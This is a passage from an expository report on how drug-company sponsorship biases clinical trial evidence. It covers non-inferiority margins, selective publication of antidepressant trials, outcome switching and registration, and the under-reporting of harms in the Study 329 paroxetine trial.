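Trials can also use outcomes that are convenient but favor neither drug. In the statin review, 189 of the 192 trials measured only surrogate outcomes, mostly laboratory values such as cholesterol, rather than heart attacks or deaths. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a statin that lowers cholesterol more does not necessarily save more lives.

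Patient selection can bias a comparison against the older drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics were tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. Assigning them to risperidone again would make the drug look less effective than it is for new patients. Researchers rarely reported excluding such patients.

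Heres and colleagues describe another form of selection in trials that continue for up to a year. Some of these trials drop everyone who has not improved after the first weeks, then report the average improvement among those who remain. That is reasonable for studying relapse, but it overstates how well a drug works in the patients who start it.

Heres and colleagues stress that most of these problems were subtle and that they had no proof any of them changed a result. Proof would require repeating the trial with the suspect feature corrected.

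### Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority trial allows the new drug to be worse than the old one by up to a set amount, called the margin. Suppose the old drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points and the margin is 8 points. The new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −8. The table shows how four possible results would fare with this margin and with a stricter one.

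| New drug's effect minus old drug's | 95% confidence interval | Margin of 8 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to 1 | Passes | Passes |
| −3 | −7 to 1 | Passes | Fails |
| −4 | −7 to −1 | Passes | Fails |
| −5 | −9 to −1 | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, the new drug is significantly worse than the old one and still counts as non-inferior with the wider margin.

If patients on the old drug improve by 20 points, a margin of 8 allows the new drug to achieve an improvement of only 12, or 60% as much. Heres and colleagues found two trials of ziprasidone with thresholds just over 60%, and called this standard hardly acceptable. It may be even looser than it sounds, because patients on placebo often improve too. If they improve by 10 points, the old drug adds 10 and the new drug adds only 2. Guidance from American and European regulators typically aims to preserve at least half of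 the old drug's effect over placebo, which in this example would mean a margin of no more than 5.

Companies have a financial reason to prefer wide margins, because if two drugs are equally good, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to show non-inferiority. There are also good reasons to run non-inferiority trials, since a new drug that is about as effective as an old one may be safer or cheaper.

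A margin can also turn out wider than the trial's planners intended. Suppose they expect 10% of patients with an established heart stent to have a serious complication, and accept up to 4 percentage points more with a new stent. If the actual rate with the established stent is 5%, the same margin permits a rate of 9% with the new one, nearly double. NEJM Journal Watch, reporting on a review of 58 stent trials, warns that trials with large margins can find no difference between treatments even when the results differ substantially.

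Small losses can accumulate if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. If three successive drugs each keep 80% of the previous one's effect, all three could pass a 60% threshold in large enough trials, but the third would be only about half as effective as the original. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied registered and published trials and concluded that the margins in use do not prevent such losses on average.

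In the sample that Flacco and colleagues studied, 55 of the 57 industry-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials (96%) had favorable results. (An equivalence trial tests whether two treatments differ by no more than a margin in either direction.) *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, a reply by Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), reports favorable results in 20 of the other 28 (71%). But in their own collection of 175 non-inferiority comparisons from 1993 to 2009, 83% were favorable, with no important difference by funder, so the design seems likely to produce a favorable result whoever funds the trial.

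Non-inferiority and equivalence designs explain little of the overall gap, though. The figures from Flacco and colleagues imply that among trials that aimed to show superiority, about 75% of the industry-funded ones were favorable, compared with about 61% of the others. Non-inferiority and equivalence designs made up 31% of industry-funded trials and about 20% of other trials. If the other trials had used these designs as often as companies did, their share of favorable results would have risen only from 63% to 64%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of drugs, doses and outcomes, or which trials were published.

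### Measured results and network meta-analysis

Sponsors' trials contradict each other less when researchers compare measured effects instead of conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht et al., 2009), by a team that overlapped with Heres's, pooled symptom scores from 78 blinded studies, 49 of them mainly funded by companies. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points and quetiapine by 3.7, and risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2. These results form a consistent ranking, with olanzapine first, risperidone second and quetiapine third. Leaving out the company-funded studies did not change the main findings.

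This is partly because Leucht and colleagues chose the outcome in advance, so a favorably worded abstract could not affect their result. They also excluded unblinded studies, which they had previously found to favor the sponsor. The ranking therefore shows that the better-run trials broadly agree, but it does not show that all sponsored trials are reliable.

Pooling trials also can't correct for a poor choice of dose. Clozapine did not significantly beat risperidone overall, but it did better by 6.6 points in the two studies with average clozapine doses above 400 mg a day. Leucht and colleagues consider low doses the most likely reason for clozapine's poor results. This is some of the best evidence that dose choice affected the results, but it comes from two studies, and a statistical test across the wider set found no significant effect of dose.

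Gartlehner, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence*, examined 20 head-to-head trials of antidepressants. The same drugs had response rates 7% higher (interval 2% to 11%) when their maker paid for the trial than when it did not. This would raise a response rate of 60% to about 64%, a difference Gartlehner and colleagues considered too small to matter clinically. The economist Tamar Oostrom has since compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors, to help separate the sponsor's influence on results from the effect of sponsors choosing promising drugs to test.

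For statins, *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) provides the main counter-evidence. It used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between drugs with indirect ones. For example, if placebo trials show that drug A lowers LDL cholesterol (the "bad" kind) by 50 mg/dL and drug B lowers it by 40, then A should beat B by about 10 in a direct trial. If A leads by 16 in trials funded by its own maker but by only 4 in trials funded by B's maker, each sponsor's drug is doing 6 mg/dL better than the rest of the evidence predicts.

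Company money may also have influenced the placebo trials, so a real analysis can't assume their results are correct. Naci and colleagues marked the drug the sponsor would want to win in each company-funded trial. Their model estimated the average advantage of the marked drugs across the network, along with the true effect of each statin at each dose. The network had 183 trials, 37 of them without industry sponsorship.

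The marked drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by an extra 1.77 mg/dL, with an interval from 11.12 more to 7.66 less. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval includes biases large enough to reverse the order of two similar statins. Naci and colleagues acknowledge that this test had low power. They rely more on the side-by-side results, in which company-funded and other trials found similar effects for the same statins at the same doses.

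Naci and colleagues' result is compatible with the very large odds ratios that Bero and colleagues found, because Bero's team counted which drug won, while Naci's tested whether the measured effects were accurate. A trial of a high dose of one statin against a low dose of another can pass Naci's test, because the network treats each dose as a separate treatment, but the trial will still favor the drug given at the higher dose.

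Differences in strength also explain some of the wins. AstraZeneca, which makes the newer statin rosuvastatin, funded all the direct trials against Pfizer's atorvastatin. Pfizer funded most of the trials of atorvastatin against earlier statins. But if newer statins won only because they were stronger, they would win whoever funded the trial. The odds ratio of 20 suggests that sponsors also chose drug pairs, doses or outcomes that suited them, or published selectively.

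Naci and colleagues argue that this should not be called bias, a term they reserve for over- or underestimates of a treatment's true effect. This definition is reasonable for estimating a drug's effect at a given dose. But a doctor who reads only that one statin beat another can still choose the wrong drug, even if every cholesterol measurement was correct.

Statins are also a favorable case for sponsored research. LDL cholesterol is measured in a laboratory, which leaves less room for judgment than a psychiatric rating. The effect of dose is well known, so an unfair comparison is easier to spot. Companies also tested their statins against rivals' products unusually often. Naci and colleagues could not repeat the test for deaths, because companies had funded almost all the trials that reported them.

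## Selective reporting, and what changed when outcomes had to be registered

Almost all the comparisons so far rely on published results. If companies publish only their successful trials, a drug will look better than it is, even if every published result is accurate. According to *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

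Authors can also report results selectively within a trial. They may measure ten outcomes and report only the best two, present a minor outcome as the main one, or leave out adverse events.

Readers can't detect any of this from the paper alone, so researchers who study selective reporting compare papers with records made before the results were known, such as trial protocols, public registry entries and regulators' files. They check whether each planned trial led to a paper, and whether the paper reports every planned outcome with its original status as primary or secondary.

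### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has unusually complete records of clinical trials. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and must specify the outcomes and analysis in the protocol in advance. It later submits the results of that analysis with the raw data, which FDA statisticians use for their own checks. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency or change the main outcome afterward, regardless of what it publishes in journals.

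In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to check the literature on 12 antidepressants. They identified 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients and searched for a paper on each, writing to the manufacturer if they found none. They classed a trial as questionable if, for example, the drug failed on the primary outcome but did significantly better than placebo on several secondary ones.

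| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files (51%) positive. Unpublished trials and altered reports both contributed to the difference. If the 51 trials had been published with the FDA's verdicts, 37 (73%) would have been positive.

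The FDA's figure is about what one would expect from drugs of this strength. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as a standardized effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, and the FDA data gave 0.31. With an effect of that size, a trial of 150 patients in two equal groups, close to the typical size of these trials, has about a 48% chance of reaching statistical significance. A 94% success rate is therefore implausibly high, even though each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials.

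The journal articles gave an effect size of 0.41, 32% larger than the 0.31 from the FDA's data on all the trials. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave 0.37. So missing trials added about 0.06 to the apparent benefit, and differences between the papers and the FDA's data added about 0.04. In the 11 altered reports, the drug had failed on the planned primary outcome. Nine of the papers omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favorable one.

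The amount of missing evidence varied widely between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalyzed the same data, every fluoxetine trial was published in a journal, but 67% of the bupropion trials were not. Even for fluoxetine, the effect was about 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

A funnel plot, a common check for missing trials, would not have revealed the problem. It plots each trial's effect against its precision, and a lack of small trials with poor results suggests that some went unpublished. The published antidepressant trials showed no such gap for any of the 12 drugs, probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153).

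Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Editors' preferences explain the missing trials more easily than the altered reports, because authors chose which outcomes to emphasize. The search also excluded articles that combined several trials, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials were probably published that way. Because companies sponsored all 74 trials, the study can't establish whether they report more selectively than other researchers. Its results still show that selective reporting could produce a large funding effect without any false measurements.

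Reporting bias extends beyond antidepressants. By 2010, *Reporting bias in medical research* had collected cases from 40 conditions and about 50 treatments. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* cites an analysis of another antidepressant, reboxetine, in which published data overestimated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%. But researchers tend to investigate drugs they already have doubts about, so a list of cases can't show how common the problem is.

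### What improved for newer antidepressants

The rules on registering and reporting trials changed while these drugs were on the market. The US government launched the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2004, a group of editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law required companies and researchers to register many trials and post their results.

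In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials (15) positive, and journals reported all of these as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs (the 2008 paper had counted 3 of 36). Journals overstated the effect size by 0.05 (0.29 against 0.24), down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

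That is a clear improvement, but it varied by drug. All five negative trials of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, were published as negative, compared with two of five for desvenlafaxine and none of five for vilazodone. A company's decisions about its trials are not independent, so this evidence is closer to a sample of four drugs than to a sample of 15 negative trials.

Two of the desvenlafaxine trials appeared only in an article that pooled them. That article used a different method from the planned analysis to handle patients who dropped out, and it reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analysis instead, the effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

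The other six missing trials never reached a journal, and the list of trials in the 2022 paper gives no public registry number for any of them. It gives one for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in some form. Of the 8 negative trials with a registry number, 6 were published as negative, compared with 1 of the 7 without. This difference is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide. But five of those seven trials were of vilazodone, and trials without a number may simply be older, from a time when companies published fewer trials whatever the results.

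Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have had a similar effect even without the rules. The share of trials that the FDA judged positive barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Registration should not have changed it, since companies already had to tell the FDA in advance which outcomes they would measure.

### Changed outcomes in gabapentin trials

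FDA files are less useful for off-label uses, which the agency has not approved, because a company that does not seek approval does not have to submit its trials. Lawsuits over gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, made the manufacturer's documents available. Vedula, Bero, Scherer and Dickersin (2009) compared these documents with published papers on gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Hugentobler (2010), in *SLR*, summarizes their findings.

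Internal documents were available for 20 trials sponsored by Pfizer and Parke-Davis, 12 of which were published. In 8 of the 12, the published primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol. The 12 protocols named 21 primary outcomes, of which 6 went unreported and 4 were reported as secondary outcomes. The publications presented 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new. Trials whose planned primary outcome was not statistically significant were either not reported in full or reported with a changed primary outcome.

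Some publications also left out patients. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* compared internal reports of ten gabapentin trials with the main publication on each. For three trials, the report and the publication gave different numbers of patients assigned to treatment, and one publication omitted 40% of the trial's patients.

The evidence calls for some caution because it came out of litigation. According to *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Dickersin received the documents to prepare an expert report for lawyers suing Pfizer. The company denied trying to mislead doctors, and ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* reports its complaint that the study came from a report written for litigation. Researchers on one of the trials also objected, in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*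 (Gordh, Jensen and Kalso, 2010). But who pays for the comparison doesn't change whether a protocol and a paper name the same primary outcome. The lawsuits are more of a problem for generalizing the findings, because people sue over the worst cases.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence that registration matters comes from publicly funded research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each trial tested a drug or supplement for preventing or treating heart and artery disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. One trial in each group showed harm, and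 the rest found no significant effect.

None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration removes the extra chances of success that come from measuring many outcomes. A useless treatment has about a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one of 20 independent outcomes, but only a 2.5% chance on a single outcome that the investigators named in advance. Real outcomes, such as heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, are correlated, so the 40% figure would be lower in practice.

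The later trials support this explanation. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome. These figures are upper limits, because some investigators would have reported the original outcome anyway.

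The timing fits less well, because 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Their investigators registered them before publication but after work had begun, in some cases many years after. Late registration can still prevent a switch of outcomes if nobody has seen the results, but it is a much weaker safeguard than registration before the first patient enrolls. Because no early trial was registered and every later one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

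Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparators.** The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after.
- **Unpublished failures.** Large NHLBI trials nearly always get published. If more failures had gone unpublished after 2000, the success rate would have risen.
- **Weaker treatments.** Fewer effective heart drugs were reaching the market. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that this matters, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. But a treatment that did well in early studies can still fail in a large trial.
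- **Better ordinary care.** If all patients receive better care, a new treatment has less room to improve their health. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the fall.
- **Closer public oversight.** The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The kind of outcome also changed, but this explains little of the fall in the success rate. More than half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is easier to improve than the heart attacks, deaths and other clinical events that most of the later trials counted. But judging from the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, success also fell among trials with clinical events as the primary outcome. About 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

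Results for death from any cause help separate the explanations, because investigators can't easily redefine death. If freedom to choose outcomes were the only thing that changed, effects on total mortality should have stayed about the same. But 5 of the 24 earlier trials that reported total mortality found a significant reduction, compared with at most 1 of the 25 later trials. The difference is not statistically significant. If it is real, it suggests that the later treatments were less effective, or that ordinary care had improved and left less room for them to help.

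*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, 8% is low, but the 57% before 2000 is at least as unusual. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish cause. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but the data don't show how much.

### Why public trials are indirect evidence about industry

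Kaplan and Irvin warn that their results may not apply to industry trials. Companies have a stronger financial reason to choose favorable outcomes, so registration could affect them more. But they can also choose comparators, doses and patients that make success likely, which registration does not prevent. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that companies may design trials to show that a product works, while the NHLBI funds trials where there is real doubt.

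Success rates in industry trials have stayed high since registration became standard. The share of favorable results was 82% in Flacco and colleagues' 2011 sample and 92% among the most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022. Successful trials tend to be cited more, so the second figure is probably too high for industry trials in general, but both are far above the NHLBI's 8%.

Companies also contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later NHLBI trials, and nearly all of those 23 still found no benefit. As in the drug reviews by Nejstgaard and colleagues, who controlled the trial may matter more than who paid for it.

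The earlier NHLBI trials also suggest that researchers without a product to sell may choose favorable outcomes to report when they can. If registration restrains companies and public researchers equally, it will make the published results of both more accurate without closing the gap between them. Oostrom's comparisons of the same drugs under different sponsors are more direct evidence about that gap.

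### Outcome switching after registration

Registration only works if someone compares the paper with the registry. In the *COMPare* project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a team at Oxford checked, in real time, all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's original protocol or, if they couldn't find one, its registry entry, and wrote to the journal about any undeclared difference.

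They found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a trial counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome. Of the 97 planned primary outcomes, 76% appeared correctly as primary outcomes, and 13 trials left out at least one entirely. Only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes appeared. The papers also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that were not labeled as new.

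| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 2 |

The editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every secondary outcome. The *New England Journal* added that readers could compare the documents themselves.

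It is reasonable to say that some registered outcomes are poor choices, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The CONSORT guideline allows authors to change outcomes if they say so and explain why, and Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct. Lack of space is hard to accept as a reason for leaving out registered outcomes when the papers added so many new ones. Readers would also struggle to check for themselves, since the team needed between one and seven hours for each trial.

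The details are easy to get wrong. The protocol for one hepatitis C trial called for measuring the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal* insisted that its paper reported this measurement, but the paper's figure came from the fourth week of treatment.

COMPare did not test whether the changes made treatments look better, or whether they were more common in company trials. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined the direction of the changes and found that they favored significant results in half the trials. So some switching probably reflects carelessness or sensible changes of plan, but the practice biases the literature toward positive findings.

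### Registered reports

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. The journal reviews the research question and methods and decides whether to publish before the results are known. Authors and editors therefore have much less reason to prefer a positive result, and reviewers can object to a weak design while there is still time to change it.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is close to the 94% that Turner and colleagues found for published antidepressant trials, although few psychology studies have a product at stake. Journals' and authors' preference for positive results can apparently produce a very one-sided literature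 without a sponsor.

Researchers choose whether to use registered reports, so those papers and ordinary ones may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. For example, someone who doubts a famous finding may prefer a registered report because the journal will publish the result even if the finding fails to replicate. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, tried to reduce this problem by matching registered reports closely with ordinary papers, and noted that relatively little evidence existed on whether the format works as intended.

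The format is also rare in the journals where sponsorship matters most. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but Turner and colleagues report that major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### Compliance with registration and reporting rules

Public results databases make trial results available even if no journal publishes them, because the trial's sponsor must post them. In the United States, the results must include all primary and secondary outcomes and are usually due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, are exempt. The law requiring this dates from 2007, but it took effect in practice only for trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*.

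Many trial results are still missing. On March 30, 2026, the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, according to Wicks and Clissold's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026). Some of these companies and researchers had submitted results that had not yet passed quality control. The FDA said that 29.6% of the trials it analyzed had no submitted results, but it did not say which years it had covered, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

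The FDA says that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. The antidepressant evidence makes this plausible, but the 29.6% figure can't confirm it, because nobody outside the sponsors knows what the missing results show. The figure also combines companies with other researchers, so it doesn't show which group complies less.

Enforcement has been weak. According to Turner and colleagues, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected by 2022. The FDA has since sent some formal notices of noncompliance, most recently to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

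In Europe, sponsors posted only 48% of results within the legal time limit, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that by the agency's own figures, fewer than 10% of due trials were missing results. Both figures could be correct, since a result posted late counts as a failure only in the first. Outsiders may also count a trial as late because they don't know that its sponsor received an extension.

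Posted results can also be incomplete. Bruckner notes that European regulators do not appear to check whether the documents contain everything the law requires, and that earlier research found some that lacked basic outcome data.

Compliance seems better for studies that the FDA requires or a company agrees to when a drug is approved. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, describes 2026 research which found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. The regulator knows which of these studies are due and can ask for them.

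## How harms go missing from sponsored trial reports

A drug company, like a cigarette maker, benefits when a study of harms finds no difference. Trials easily produce that finding even when everyone involved is honest, because planners recruit enough patients to detect the drug's benefit, and most serious harms are far rarer.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 500. If a trial gives the drug to 300 patients, the chance that none of them will have liver failure is (499/500)³⁰⁰, or about 55%, so even a careful trial of this size will record no cases more often than not. The company would need to treat about 1,500 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a trial finds no cases among 300 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100.

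One case also proves little if the same harm occurs in people who don't take the drug. If 1 in 500 untreated patients has a heart attack during the trial and the drug doubles that rate, the trial needs nearly 12,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Study 329, an antidepressant trial discussed below, was designed to have the same chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit with 100 patients per group. It also lasted only eight weeks, too short to reveal a harm that takes a year to develop.

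Trials rarely have a primary outcome for harm, because investigators can name the expected benefit in advance but may not foresee the side effects. They typically ask patients an open question, such as "Have you felt different since your last visit?", and write down the answer. Someone later sorts these notes into categories and chooses how broad and how precise to make them. Registering a primary outcome for benefit does little to limit those choices.

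### Finding a harm and calling the drug safe

*Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compared 275 studies of inhaled steroids funded by the drug's manufacturer with 229 that had no drug company funding. Statistically significant adverse effects appeared in 34.5% of the manufacturer-funded studies and 65.1% of the others, a ratio of 0.53 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.64). After adjustment for design features such as dose, the ratio was 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15), so the two groups no longer clearly differed.

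The manufacturer-funded studies therefore seem to have found fewer harms mainly because of their designs. Whether this is bias depends on why the companies chose those designs. A study may correctly find that a low dose has few side effects, and that dose may be the one most patients take. But a company could also choose a low dose to hide side effects. The adjustment removes the effect of the choice in both cases, so it can't show which reason the company had.

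Among studies that found a significant increase in adverse effects, authors with manufacturer funding were also 3.68 times as likely as other authors to conclude that the drug was safe (2.14 to 6.33). Their studies' designs may have led to milder harms, but the gap is large.

Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, reviewed six comparisons by funding source, including this one, and found the same split. One survey of 370 trials found that industry-sponsored trials reported adverse effects more completely than others. For two products, manufacturer-funded studies found a smaller risk of harm, but only in unplanned subgroup analyses. Four of the six comparisons found that authors with industry funding were more likely to call a drug safe. Golder and Loke concluded that funding may not be a major threat to the raw data on harms,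 and that interpretation is the greater worry. However, they reviewed published data, so their conclusion does not account for adverse events that were never published.

### Published and unpublished versions of the same trial

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that looked for adverse events missing from published trial reports. Some compared a journal article with an unpublished account of the same trial, such as the clinical study report, a much longer document that a company prepares for regulators. The median share of published versions that contained information on adverse events was 46%, compared with 95% of unpublished versions.

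In eleven studies that counted individual adverse events, a reader with only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. Many of the missing events were probably minor, since journals have limited space and trials record even complaints such as headaches. For serious events, the share missed ranged from 2% to 100%. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of six psychiatric drugs, which found that journal articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides in the trial summaries.

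Yet adding the unpublished data seldom changed the estimated risk much. In 20 meta-analyses, it usually narrowed the confidence interval but did not change the direction or significance of the result. Three increases in risk became significant, and one stopped being significant. The estimates may have changed little partly because articles omit events from both treatment groups. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 40 patients on a drug and 20 on placebo have a bad reaction. If the article leaves out half of the reactions in each group, the remaining 20 and 10 still give a ratio of two, but the drug appears to cause 10 extra reactions instead of 20.

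Golder and colleagues warn that the stable ratios are only weakly reassuring, because the harms were rare and the confidence intervals were wide. Publication bias may also make their sample overstate the problem. They compared documents by publication status, not by funder, so their figures don't show that companies omit more harms than universities do.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329 in the 1990s to test its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. The patients took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. In their 2001 journal article, Keller and colleagues called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015).

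Le Noury's team reanalyzed the trial under an initiative that invites outsiders to republish misreported trials if the sponsor won't correct them. GSK had declined to correct the 2001 article, saying it reflected the honest views of its authors. The team followed the original protocol and found that neither drug was significantly better than placebo on any outcome in the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a smaller gap than the 4 points the trial's planners had set as the minimum that would matter to patients. The only significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol.

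Reanalyzing the harms took much more work. Several people handle a report of a side effect before it reaches a journal, and in Study 329 information was lost at each stage.

The investigators wrote adverse events on paper forms, and company staff then copied the events into a listing. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 93 patients, mostly those who had withdrawn. The forms of the 31 who took paroxetine contained 159 events, but the listing had 136.

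Next, the company translated the investigators' words into standard terms from its own coding dictionary. It coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings. Le Noury's team recoded the investigators' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm or attempted suicide. The team's coders did not know which treatment each patient had received.

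The article then grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", giving 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, so the ratio rises from less than 2 to about 4.

Finally, the article listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients. Recording one problem under several terms can therefore keep it off the list. If 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated (13%), and coders recorded four as agitated, four as anxious and four as nervous, each term would cover only 4.3% of patients and none would be listed.

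These steps had a modest effect on the total. The article implied that patients on paroxetine had 1.2 times as many adverse events as those on placebo, and the reanalysis gave 1.4. The important change was in one category, which the total conceals:

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
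| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Le Noury and colleagues did not run significance tests on harms, because they knew of no valid way to interpret them. As a rough guide, though, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 against 1 about one time in five, and 11 against 2 about one time in 50. The higher count is due partly to recoding and partly to the reanalysis including the weeks in which patients were coming off the drug, when withdrawal can cause psychiatric symptoms.

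Investigators' judgments about what caused each event hid more of the difference between paroxetine and placebo. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but the article reported that the treating investigators blamed the drug in only one of the eleven cases. In another case, an investigator who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo called the event "definitely related" to the treatment, because the placebo had failed to help.

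The reanalysis team checked only a third of the forms, and its members acknowledge that other reasonable coding decisions would give different counts. One member had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another to analyze documents for a class action over the trial. Blind coding reduces the risk of bias from these ties, and the team posted its data so that others could recode them. The psychiatric excess also appears in the 2001 article's own figures once the headaches and dizziness are removed.

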